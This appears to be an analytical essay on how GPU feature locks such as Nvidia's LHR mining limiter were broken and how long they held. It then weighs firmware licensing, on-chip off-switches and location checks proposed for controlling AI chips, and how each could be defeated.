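On 15 March 2021, 18 days after the RTX 3060 went on sale, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) reported that driver 470.05, which Nvidia itself had signed, let the card mine at full speed. Nvidia had released this development version to programmers and to members of Microsoft's Windows Insider test programme. It admitted that the driver contained internal code that removed the limit "in some configurations", and withdrew it. But many people already had copies, and the driver had no expiry date.

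Smith pointed out that the card accepted the driver because it was a signed Nvidia driver. The handshake had worked as designed, but a signature can't show whether a program was approved by mistake. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limit, so owners had no unrestricted version to go back to. Now miners had one they could keep using indefinitely, since they have little need for the improvements in later drivers.

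The accidental driver still checked the width of the card's PCIe link, and Nvidia also checked whether a monitor was connected. Large mining rigs often attach many cards to one computer through narrow links, with no monitors, so these checks could identify a rig whatever algorithm it ran. But they relied on conditions outside the chip, and some miners used dummy HDMI plugs to imitate a monitor. The driver also worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. A gamer with one card and a monitor could therefore mine at full speed more easily than the large operations that most worried Nvidia.

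Nvidia could not recall driver 470.05, so it changed the cards. RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 required driver 466.27 or newer, which ruled out 470.05, an older driver despite its higher number. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse in the new chips to make them reject older BIOSes, and that the new BIOS rejected older drivers. This would be rollback protection spread over the chip, firmware and driver.

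HEXUS relayed a report that the revised cards would also have a new device ID. The new ID alone might have stopped an unmodified copy of 470.05, because the driver's list of supported cards would not have included it. Whichever method Nvidia used, it did not affect cards already sold, whose owners could keep using the accidentally released driver.

Nvidia then extended the limit to other models. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling announced that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have it from late May 2021. These models had gone on sale without a limit, so card makers put an LHR label on the new boxes.

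The same label covered several versions of the limit. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* lists version 2 on the cards that Nvidia revised in 2021 and on the new RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti. Version 3 arrived in January 2022 with the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB model of the RTX 3080.

### Mining without triggering the limit

In August 2021, the mining program NBMiner raised the speed of LHR cards from about 50% to about 70% of their full rate. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (15 August 2021) described this as working around the restriction. According to the release notes for NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.0*, users could choose a target speed. A higher target gave a higher hash rate but was more likely to trigger the limit, which then cut the rate sharply. The developers found that 68% was stable on most computers.

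A higher target in NBMiner still triggered the limit, so the detector was evidently still running. NBMiner apparently kept its workload just short of what the detector would recognise as mining. The protection in the driver, firmware and chip therefore still worked as Nvidia intended, but the detector failed to recognise some mining.

A detector that infers a program's purpose from its behaviour needs a threshold. A strict one slows games or scientific programs that use memory in a similar way to mining, while a lenient one lets a miner do a lot of work without triggering it. Stronger signatures or more fuses would not have removed this trade-off. Nvidia sold these cards to gamers and could not risk slowing their games, which probably limited how strict the threshold could be.

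Developers improved their partial unlocks slowly. 2Miners measured 67% of full speed with NBMiner's August 2021 version and 72% with the version of 24 November. On an RTX 3080 Ti, the November version ran Ethash at 83–85 MH/s, roughly 30% faster than the 64 MH/s the card reached when fully limited. A rival program, lolMiner, reached 79% before full unlocks appeared in May 2022, according to Lolliedieb's *lolMiner 1.50 public beta*.

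The developers of another program, T-Rex, found a way to use the rest of the chip. Tyson (2021) reported on 8 October that T-Rex could split a card between two coins, using about 30% of its capacity for Ethereum and 70% for a coin such as Ergo or Ravencoin. The card needed enough memory to hold both coins' datasets. HotHardware's *Crypto Miners Found A Clever Workaround To NVIDIA's GeForce Hashrate Limiter* described the result as essentially full mining performance with the limit still in place.

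Two-coin mining weakened the limit to the extent that the other coin paid well, even though it mined Ethereum at only 30% of full speed, less than the 50% that the limit allowed. Nvidia wanted to make the cards unattractive to miners, and miners care about total income.

### The theft of Nvidia's source code

In late February 2022, the criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of data from Nvidia. In a message quoted by Sophos, the group demanded a firmware update that would remove the limit from all RTX 30 cards, and threatened to leak a folder of hardware files if Nvidia refused. On 1 March it instead demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022).

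The group also offered to sell a bypass for version 2 of the limit, reportedly for $1 million (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass*). PC Gamer could not confirm that the bypass existed (*Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*), and the group apparently never released it, so it does not count as a break here.

Lapsus$ did publish some of the stolen files. In *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code*, AleksandarK described a 75 GB archive of more than 400,000 files, mostly source code. A contributor to the same forum thread wrote that the archive contained the source code of Nvidia's drivers and firmware, and the program Nvidia used to sign firmware, but doubted that it contained the signing keys. Even without the keys, anyone with the files could study how the limit worked and look for bugs in it. This had been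 harder before because Nvidia had kept quiet about the detector.

### The full unlock of May 2022

On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program could fully unlock some LHR cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). The unlock covered every version of the limit except version 3. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports that an RTX 3080 Ti rose from 77 to about 108–110 MH/s in a test, while a 12 GB RTX 3080 with version 3 stayed at around 65 MH/s. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions owners of one RTX 3060 model who saw no improvement.

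Rivals caught up within days. NBMiner's developers announced a full unlock on 8 May, and Kryptex's *Changelog* (2022) lists full unlocks for T-Rex on 11 May and GMiner on 12 May. GMiner and NBMiner reached 90% on LHR version 3 by 17 May. NiceHash announced 90% two days later, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported.

NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. KitGuru reported that the unlock worked only for Ethash. On its own, this could mean that NiceHash had found a better way to keep the limiter from recognizing mining.

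The rival programs, however, probably defeated the protection itself, either by changing the running driver or by using it to change a setting on the card. Both lolMiner's full unlock and NebuTech's *NBMiner v41.0* needed administrator rights. A program needs such rights to interfere with a driver, but not normally to change the pattern of its own work. lolMiner's full unlock covered every algorithm that the limit affected, and lolMiner went back to its older 79% method on drivers it did not support. NBMiner v41.0 dropped the earlier partial mode.

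Dependence on particular drivers is a weaker clue, because NBMiner's partial mode had also failed with one Windows driver. Still, NebuTech's *NBMiner v42.0* extended the full unlock to all drivers before version 515, but not to 515 or newer. Nvidia had evidently changed something the unlock relied on, though not necessarily to block it.

NiceHash may have used the same method as its rivals, since the programs appeared close together and several recommended the same Windows driver, 512.15. It is unknown whether any of the developers broke into the card's firmware or only took control of the driver. The leaked source code appeared about ten weeks before the first full unlock and may have helped, but there is no direct evidence that any of them used it.

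### Which layer made the decision

Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limit in driver 522.25 about a month later. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported the change on 13 October and noted that Nvidia's release notes did not mention it. For PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, a tester used an RTX 3080 Ti to mine Ethereum Classic, which has a nearly identical algorithm. The card ran at 75 MH/s with an older driver and just over 103 MH/s with the new one.

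Nvidia's removal of the limit is better evidence of what each layer did than any of the breaks. The new driver raised the speed without changing the card's fuses or BIOS, so they cannot have imposed the limit without the driver. They probably made the card reject drivers that Nvidia had not approved. The code that triggered the slowdown must have been in the driver itself or in signed firmware that the driver loads onto the card each time it starts.

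In March 2021, the driver layer failed because of Nvidia's own mistake, while the signature checks held. In August 2021, NBMiner avoided recognition without breaking the protection at any layer. The May 2022 unlocks probably defeated the protection around the driver, and perhaps some of the firmware's protection too. No known unlock required changing a fuse.

### From 18 days to more than 14 months

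The lifetime of LHR depends on which cards and which breaks count:

| Break | First sale of the cards | Date of the break | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed in some set-ups (Nvidia's accidental driver) | 25 February 2021 (original RTX 3060) | 15 March 2021 | 18 days |
| About 70% (NBMiner) | Mid- to late May 2021 (revised cards) | 15 August 2021 | About 3 months |
| 100% (NiceHash) | Mid- to late May 2021 (revised cards) | 7 May 2022 | Just under a year |
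| 100% (NiceHash) | 25 February 2021 (original RTX 3060) | 7 May 2022 | A little over 14 months |
| 90% on version 3 (GMiner and NBMiner) | January 2022 | 17 May 2022 | About 4 months |

If a lock ends when a public method restores the function, the original RTX 3060's lock lasted 18 days, because ordinary owners could then mine at full speed with a driver Nvidia had released by accident. That figure reflects Nvidia's release process more than how hard the lock was to attack. Counting only breaks by outsiders gives 14 months, but this overstates the lock's resistance to attack, since owners of the original card had little reason to attack a lock they could already avoid.

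The revised cards give the best estimate of the lock's strength because the accidental driver did not work on them and many people wanted to mine with them. Nobody fully broke their lock for almost a year, but for most of that time miners could get about 70% of full speed or split the card between two coins.

Version 3 is harder to classify because 90% is still a partial break. TechPowerUp expected a full unlock to follow, but it is unclear whether one did before Nvidia removed the limit in October 2022. If none did, version 3 is a censored case at about nine months. The partial break came quickly, probably because developers had already worked on the earlier versions for a year.

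False reports can also make a lock seem to have failed earlier than it did. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* found that March 2021 headlines about Chinese miners cracking the limit were wrong, and cited industry experts who considered a crack almost impossible. Before NiceHash's release, someone distributed a supposed LHR unlocker that was malware.

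The value of an unlock fell sharply over this period. In March 2021, Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day. At its list price of $329, which many buyers exceeded, the card would have paid for itself in 66 days. By May 2022, Tom's Hardware estimated that even an RTX 3080 Ti would earn only about $3.50 a day and need nearly a year to break even. Ethereum ended mining just over four months after NiceHash's announcement, so anyone who bought a card because of the unlock probably lost money.

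## How long each kind of limit held, and who broke it

The table below lists the documented locks in order of first sale. A component counts as authenticated if something the owner could not alter verified that it came from the vendor. Drivers usually fail this test, because the owner controls the operating system that checks them. Some fuses probably control a circuit directly, so there is no program to authenticate. Times run to the first full public break and are lower bounds for unbroken locks.

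| Product and limit | Where recorded | What acted on it | Authenticated? | First sale | First partial break | First full break | Time held | Who broke it | What stayed locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 256, Quadro functions | Strap resistors | Driver | No | Oct 1999 | – | Jul 2000 | 9 months | Hobbyists | Nothing known |
| GTX 480, Tesla driver mode | Strap settings in flash | Driver | No | Apr 2010 | – | Mar 2011 | 11 months | Hobbyist | Double-precision speed, error correction |
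| HD 6950, shaders | Video BIOS | Firmware | No | Mid-Dec 2010 | – | 26 Dec 2010 | Under 2 weeks | Hobbyists | Nothing on the first cards |
| GTX 690, Quadro screen support | Strap resistors | Driver | No | May 2012 | – | Mar 2013 | 10 months | Hobbyist | The second GPU, at first |
| GeForce cards, video encoding cap | Driver | Driver | No | Feb–Jul 2014 (start of cap) | – | Jul 2016–Jul 2018 | 2 to 4½ years | Independent developer | Nothing known |
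| GTX 900, BIOS settings | Flash | Firmware | No, only the flashing program checked | Sep 2014 | – | Oct 2014 | About 1 month | Hobbyists | Fan control (next row) |
| GTX 900, fan control by outside firmware | Chip's access rules | Control processors | Yes | Sep 2014 | – | None known | Over 12 years | – | Fan control |
| GTX 10, BIOS settings | Flash | Firmware | Yes | May 2016 | By Aug 2023 (other boards' BIOSes) | None known | Over 8½ years, to 2025 | – | Altered signed settings |
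| GTX 1080 and RTX 2080, virtual GPU | Device ID, table in driver | Driver | No | May 2016, Sep 2018 | – | By Apr 2021 | Almost 5 years, 2½ years | Independent developer | Nothing known |
| Original RTX 3060, mining (LHR) | Driver, firmware and chip | Driver or firmware it loads | Yes | Feb 2021 | – | Mar 2021 | 18 days | Nvidia, by mistake | Many large mining rigs |
| Revised RTX 30 cards, mining (LHR) | As above | As above | Yes | May 2021 | Aug 2021 (70%) | May 2022 | Just under a year | Mining software firms | Nothing known |
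| CMP 170HX, FMA speed and most memory | BIOS, fuses or both | Signed firmware | Yes | Sep 2021 | Oct 2023 (by avoiding FMA) | Jun 2026 | 57 months | Hobbyist, then academic | Next row |
| CMP 170HX, multiprocessors, fifth memory stack, NVLink | Fuses | Probably circuits | Not applicable | Sep 2021 | – | Nov 2026 | 62 months | Independent researcher | Faulty parts |
| LHR version 3, mining | Driver, firmware and chip | Driver or firmware it loads | Yes | Jan 2022 | May 2022 (90%) | None known before withdrawal | About 9 months | Mining software firms (partial) | The last 10% |
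| RTX 4090, peer-to-peer access | Driver | Driver | No | Oct 2022 | – | Apr 2024 | 18 months | Small AI company | Older copying method |
| A800, NVLink speed | Probably fuses | Probably circuits | Not applicable | Late 2022 | – | None known | About 4 years | – | The whole limit |
| H800, NVLink speed | Probably fuses | Probably circuits | Not applicable | 2023 | – | None known | Over 3½ years | – | The whole limit |
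| RTX 5090, peer-to-peer access | Driver | Driver | No | Early 2025 | – | By 2026 | Months to just over a year | Independent developer | Older copying method |
| BC-250, compute units | Unknown | Setting the host can change | No | Mining boom | – | 2026 | Several years | Hobbyists | Unstable units |

### Too many famous breaks

The table has 19 rows and 14 full breaks, but fewer independent cases. Three rows are versions of LHR, two describe the same mining card, and the RTX 5090 patch followed the one for the RTX 4090. There are perhaps a dozen separate tests of a lock, too few for precise estimates.

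Well-known breaks are also over-represented. People publish successful unlocks, but few write up failed attempts, and a lock that nobody attacks leaves no record. For example, Kate counts almost 20 products that use the GA100 chip, but the table contains only two of them, the CMP 170HX and the A800. Kate's mining cards had more working multiprocessors than Nvidia enables on the A100, so many A100s probably contain good ones that Nvidia switched off. Nobody seems to have published a case of an owner restoring them.

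Adding such products would make locks look longer-lived, especially fuse locks. Private breaks would have the opposite effect, but nobody can count those.

### No steady order by layer

Locks did not consistently get stronger with each layer from the driver down to the fuses. The HD 6950's firmware lock fell in under two weeks, while driver locks held for 18 months on the RTX 4090 and at least two years for the encoding cap. Locks that relied on the device ID also varied. Three fell after 9, 10 and 11 months, but the virtual GPU lock lasted at least two and a half years.

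Comparing limits on the same chip is more informative, because owners want the locked functions equally and have had the same time to break each limit. The program CUINFO restored compute units on some AMD cards with Fiji, Hawaii or Tonga chips. TechPowerUp reported that AMD seemed to disable some units by cutting them with a laser and others through firmware, and software could recover only those disabled in firmware. But some of the units that stayed disabled were faulty, so a failed unlock does not always mean that the lock held.

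On the CMP 170HX, the limits that needed changed fuses outlasted those that privileged firmware could override by only five months.

### Locks behind signature checks

All ten unauthenticated locks in the table failed. Their median lifetime was roughly 10 to 13 months, counting virtual GPU sharing as one case and allowing for the uncertain date on the RTX 5090. Of the six authenticated locks, three failed and three had no known full break when observation ended.

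In the Kaplan–Meier estimate for the authenticated group, the original RTX 3060 lock fails first, which lowers the estimated share of locks unbroken to 5/6. LHR version 3 leaves the sample at nine months, still unbroken. Four locks are under observation when the revised LHR cards fail, so the share falls to 5/6 × 3/4, or 63%. The CMP 170HX, one of the three remaining locks, fails at 57 months and lowers the share to 42%. Because this is the first drop below 50%, the median is 57 months, about five times that of the unauthenticated group.

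That gap depends on two old cases. Few people still care about the BIOS of a GTX 10 card, and GTX 900 owners could always get fan control by using Nvidia's own driver. Without these two, the authenticated median drops to just under a year, about the same as for the unauthenticated locks. The groups also look similar at one year, when four or five of the ten unauthenticated locks still held, compared with an estimated 63% of the authenticated ones.

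The BIOS settings on two successive generations of Nvidia cards provide better evidence. Much the same people wanted to change them on both, to raise power limits and speeds. The lock lasted about a month on the GTX 900 series, where only a program on the owner's computer checked the settings, and more than eight years on the GTX 10 series, where the chip checked them too. The chip's added check is the most likely explanation for so large a difference.

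Authentication also changed how locks were broken. The table lists no partial breaks for unauthenticated locks, probably because an owner who can edit the decision has no reason to remove only part of the limit. Four of the six authenticated locks had partial breaks, none of which required defeating the signature check. Miners stayed below the LHR detector's threshold, niconiconi avoided the slow instruction, and owners of newer GeForce cards installed BIOSes that Nvidia had signed for other boards.

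These partial breaks came much earlier than the full ones, after 3 months rather than 12 on the revised LHR cards and after 25 months rather than 57 on the CMP 170HX. They could also be nearly as useful. Mujtaba judged in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Have Been Unlocked* that LHR had not helped much, because miners could reach 70–80% of full speed before the full unlock.

### Who broke them

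Hobbyists and independent developers made nine of the 14 full breaks, all nine against unauthenticated components. Most wanted a function on a card they already owned, and they worked in their spare time with little equipment. Nvidia itself, companies that earned money from mining and an academic researcher broke the authenticated locks.

Mining software firms had the clearest financial motive. NiceHash told users they could now earn more on LHR cards with its software than with any other mining software, in an announcement quoted by The Cryptonomist. KitGuru's *Crypto miners have now fully unlocked Nvidia's RTX 30 LHR GPUs* suggests that NiceHash kept its method secret to stop rivals from copying it, but rivals caught up within days.

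Tiny Corp, the company behind tinygrad, needed peer-to-peer access for a $15,000 AI computer it was developing from gaming cards. Faster communication between the cards would make the computer more useful. Unlike NiceHash, Tiny Corp published its work, so other card owners could test and adapt it.

Pry's motive was research. His team had the skill to analyse Nvidia's firmware in detail and, according to KOCPC, built an exact simulator of the control processor to study the flaw without using a card for each experiment. Breaking the limit may not have required professional security research, though. In September 2026, Krohn described a full software unlock by another group, which had read the relevant firmware after guessing the weak key that Nvidia used to encrypt its test copies. It is unclear how much that group relied on Pry's paper.

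The criminal group Lapsus$ had the most inside information, and it wanted money and concessions from Nvidia. Criminals are the only type of attacker in this history not confirmed to have broken a limit, since Lapsus$ never released the bypass it offered for sale.

For 11 of the 14 full breaks, control of the computer was enough. Someone administering a rented machine from another country could in principle have carried out most of those 11, if the rental company gave them full control of the hardware. The other three required work on the circuit board: the first GeForce 256 conversions, the GTX 690 and Kate's attack on the fuses.

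Repeating a break also takes much less skill than discovering it. After Kate published her work, a developer called dalzyu adapted the attack to a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a cheap hobbyist circuit board, according to Popular AI. Other owners then used that version, though it didn't work for everyone.

### Effort, money and leaks

#### When people started trying

The RTX 4090's driver lock lasted 18 months, but for most of that time there was no known attempt to break it. Owners mostly reported the missing function to Nvidia as a fault. On 19 March 2024, Tiny Corp wrote that it was exploring a computer with six RTX 4090s because it was having trouble with AMD's firmware (TechPowerUp, 2024). The issue list for tinygrad's *open-gpu-kernel-modules* shows that users were reporting problems with the company's modified driver by 15 April. The public record suggests that a capable team took about four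 weeks to break the lock once it had a reason to, though the company may have started work before its announcement.

Developers had been trying to break LHR since launch, according to KitGuru, so the revised cards withstood almost a year of attempts. The RTX 4090's lock lasted longer than LHR but was probably far weaker, judging by the effort each withstood.

AMD's HD 6950 and BC-250 show the same pattern. Both had disabled compute units that owners could turn on without bypassing a signature check. Owners unlocked the HD 6950, a popular new gaming card, in under two weeks, while the lock on the BC-250, an obscure mining board, lasted several years. The methods differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but the number of interested owners probably explains much of the gap.

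#### How much an unlock was worth

The LHR and CMP 170HX limits are comparable because both applied to Nvidia chips of the same generation and relied on signed code. The limit on the revised LHR cards held for just under a year, and the CMP 170HX's held for almost five. An LHR unlock immediately raised the income of anyone mining Ethereum with an affected card, whereas the CMP 170HX already mined at full speed, so its first buyers had no use for an unlock. Part of the difference may also be technical, since the LHR unlocks perhaps only had to take control of the driver.

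People who wanted the CMP 170HX for scientific computing had little reason to spend months attacking its lock, because they had a cheap alternative. In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, niconiconi recommended a former AMD mining card that cost about $100 in China and had fast memory and no comparable limit on arithmetic. By August 2026, a memory shortage and demand from AI users had strengthened the incentive to break the lock, and Tom's Hardware described owners turning to old mining cards because new graphics cards had become so expensive.

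But a small reward can be enough when the lock is easy to remove. HD 6950 owners unlocked their cards within days for only a modest speed increase.

#### How hard the vendor tried

More effort from the vendor did not always make a lock last longer. Nvidia spread LHR over three layers, declared it unhackable and revised the cards within three months of the first failure. The encoding cap lasted at least twice as long as the revised LHR lock, although Nvidia is not known to have done much to strengthen the cap and later raised it several times.

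Nvidia's effort probably still delayed miners for a while. A commenter under TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) wrote that most people had not expected the lock to last so long. Another found the timing suspicious because Nvidia was trying to sell its remaining cards before the next generation. There is no evidence that Nvidia helped, and its next driver stopped NBMiner's full unlock, which is weak evidence that it did not.

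#### Leaked and published code

The full LHR unlock came soon after the theft of Nvidia's source code. The same files were available to anyone interested in the CMP 170HX, but that card was not fully unlocked until more than four years after the leak. If the leak sped up the LHR unlock, it was because developers already had a strong reason to study the files.

Published code had a similarly limited effect. Nvidia's open kernel modules were public for the whole 18 months that the RTX 4090's lock held, although Nvidia at first offered only early test-quality support for GeForce cards. niconiconi found that leaked circuit diagrams of the A100 matched the CMP 170HX and used them to repair a broken card, but not to remove any of its limits.

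The best explanation for the long intervals is that serious attempts to break the locks started late. Authentication explains why some locks survived once those attempts began. Money matters mainly because it attracts people with the skill and patience to try. With so few cases, a different selection could change the relative weight of these explanations.

### Repairing cards already sold

In none of these cases did the vendor manage to restore a broken lock on cards whose owners refused the repair.

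Once a driver lock is broken, the vendor can at least make the bypass inconvenient to maintain. Volunteers had to update the encoding patch for each new driver. Similarly, every Linux kernel update undoes the change on the BC-250, and the owner must rebuild the modified driver or stay on the old kernel, according to *40 CU Unlock*. Nvidia was still blocking peer-to-peer access on its consumer cards in February 2026, almost two years after the block was first broken, and volunteers were still removing it, according to *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (2026).

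Vendors had more success enforcing limits on cards they had not yet sold. AMD moved from BIOS locks to fuses, Nvidia made more of the device ID impossible to change in software, and revised RTX 3060s did not work with the accidentally released driver. In each case, owners of the earlier cards could still use what they had unlocked.

Owners of a CMP 170HX could keep the unlock by refusing any update that fixes Pry's bug and raises the minimum version number, even though they can't alter a corrected version of the signed firmware. KOCPC reports that reinstalling the driver doesn't undo the unlock.

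Nvidia probably cannot repair the fuse controller that Kate attacked. It is built into every GA100 already sold, across almost 20 products.

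## Where proposed controls on AI chips would sit

A vendor usually sets a feature lock once, at the factory. Most proposed controls on AI chips would instead have to let an approved owner use the whole chip but stop it from working if it is stolen or smuggled. This rules out cutting a circuit's connections, the strongest method vendors have used on graphics cards, because approved owners need the circuit. The chip has to accept new permissions throughout its life, check who issued them and keep a record that the owner cannot rewrite.

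The proposals put the controls at different layers, from software on the host computer to circuits spread across the chip. A failed location check only alerts a regulator, whereas a failed licence check stops the chip, which gives the owner a much stronger reason to attack the licence check.

### Offline licensing in signed firmware

Under offline licensing, an AI chip stops computing unless it regularly receives a new licence. Aarne et al. and Kulp et al. proposed the idea, and Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. The chip does not need an internet connection, since its owner could request a licence by email and load it by hand.

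The licence is a small file that identifies one chip and contains a licence number and the number of clock cycles allowed, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs it with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little over a week at 1.6 billion cycles per second. The design uses cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they roughly measure how long the chip has been in use.

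The firmware would work as follows:

1. After secure boot, it looks for a stored licence. It accepts one only if the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence used before, allows a plausible number of cycles and carries the regulator's valid signature.
2. If it finds no such licence, it reports an error and refuses all computation.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number as used and adds the allowed cycles to a counter.
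4. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer has signed, so an owner would have to alter signed firmware to substitute a different key. Signing also prevents the owner from removing the licence check.

Rollback protection has to keep out older firmware that has no licence check, but owners of chips already sold must first install the new version. If governments cannot compel them to, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. The chip could then prove its minimum version in a report signed with its own private key (device attestation).

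The record of used licences needs protected memory. If it sat in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an earlier copy and use the same licence again. Signing the record would not help, because the earlier copy would also have a valid signature. Fuses would solve this, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per weekly licence, 100 fuses would last less than two years. Every shutdown would also waste part of a licence, because the basic design loses the remaining cycles when the power goes off. Longer licences would save fuses but let a stolen chip run for longer.

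In Petrie's alternative, the chip generates a random number at each start and the regulator signs a permission for that number alone, so the scheme needs no record. The owner must contact the regulator every time the chip restarts.

Nvidia's H100 probably has the necessary protections. Its product documentation lists firmware authentication and rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the chip also has some protected memory, but not how much of it is free. Petrie estimates that developers could build a proof of concept on chips with these features in three months and a more robust version in six.

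Petrie thought the changes would probably be simpler than those for LHR, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between types of work. A cycle counter would also block one of the ways around LHR, because it runs down whatever the program does and has no detection threshold to stay below. Licensing would still be vulnerable to errors like the driver that Nvidia signed by mistake. Petrie warns that owners could keep using one flawed signed release indefinitely on chips last updated before it. The CMP 170HX lost most of its limits in 2026 through a bug in a signed program.

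The design also depends on keeping two private keys secret. Anyone with the regulator's key could issue licences, and anyone with the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that doesn't check for them. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which would protect against the theft of one regulator's key but not the theft of the manufacturer's.

Physical attacks are the main weakness Petrie concedes. An owner might tamper with the wiring so that cycles go uncounted, or disable the part that halts the chip. The firmware could compare several clocks to detect the first attack, but the defence against the second depends on details of the chip. Petrie expects physical attacks to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips and thinks they may need expensive equipment. Kate's attack on the CMP 170HX was slow and unreliable for other owners, but it needed only cheap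 parts.

### Thousands of off-switches in the silicon

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the licence check out of firmware and into thousands of small circuits to resist physical attacks. Each circuit, called a "security block", controls a part the chip needs for ordinary work, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Without a recent authorisation, that part stops working properly and the chip's results become useless.

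Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser returns a licence signed for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry, then adds to its usage allowance. The allowance falls with each operation and starts again at zero whenever the power comes on. The block needs no record of old licences, because an old licence does not match a new number.

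A repeated number would let an owner reuse a licence, but a repeat is extremely unlikely. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, they would receive about 3.65 trillion licences in total. The numbers are 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one matches any of these is about 1 in 10^26. Petrie's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but the difference has no practical effect.

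The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows up to 40,000 for the whole block. The total for 10,000 blocks is then:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would use at most 0.5% of them, and about the same share of the chip's area if they were as densely packed as the rest. The wiring that carries random numbers and licences to and from the blocks would take some more.

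The main threat Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Attackers usually need only one weak point, but here they would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the logic next to them. Kate had to disturb only one fuse controller, while a similar attack on this design would have to succeed in thousands of separate circuits. Petrie would make that harder by having the circuits run their checks at random times.

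Repeating the blocks gives much less protection against a flaw they all share, such as a mistake in the signature circuit or a predictable random-number generator. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs on one chip, including some that use no cryptography. A stolen authorisation key would still unlock every block that accepts it, so different batches of chips should use different keys.

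An owner might also write programs that use only circuits that no block controls, much as niconiconi avoided the slow instruction on the CMP 170HX. The designers would have to check before production that every useful path through the chip passes several blocks, because nobody can add blocks to a finished chip.

### A guarded processor or the chip's own counters

Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), gives the job to one separate "guarantee processor" inside a protective enclosure. This processor monitors all instructions and data that enter or leave the AI chip. If sensors in the tamper-responsive enclosure detect an intrusion, the system erases its secret keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

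FlexHEG could enforce more detailed rules than an off-switch could. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), FlexHEG's guarantee processor could count a training run's arithmetic operations without double-counting, record which data the run used, and support a claim that certain operations did not take place.

Ansari considers one enclosure easier to protect than thousands of blocks exposed across a chip, but it also creates a single point of failure. The enclosure addresses physical attacks like Kate's, but it would not stop an attack through a bug in the guarantee processor's program. More detailed rules require a longer program, with more room for bugs. FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source security processors so that outsiders can inspect them. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.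 All the chip's traffic would pass through the guarantee processor, and the effect on speed is unknown.

The cheapest approach would reuse the chip's existing performance counters. The H100 counts arithmetic operations, instructions and memory accesses, and measures its power use and the traffic on its links. A licence could cap one of these measurements, with some added logic to enforce the cap. Ansari judges this the weakest of the three approaches against a hostile owner, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. An owner who gained control of that firmware might be able to falsify the measurement. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and keep the enclosed processor for international agreements.

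### Checking location by signal delay

A location check can run mostly in software and still be hard to cheat. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 300 km away. Servers in several places can narrow down the position.

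The owner can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the answer travel faster than light. The owner also has no access to the server that makes the decision. Editing the software on the host computer therefore does not help a smuggler whose chip is far from where it should be. The chip's private key needs the most protection, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a computer in the approved country.

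Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari summarises, estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Dorsey reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

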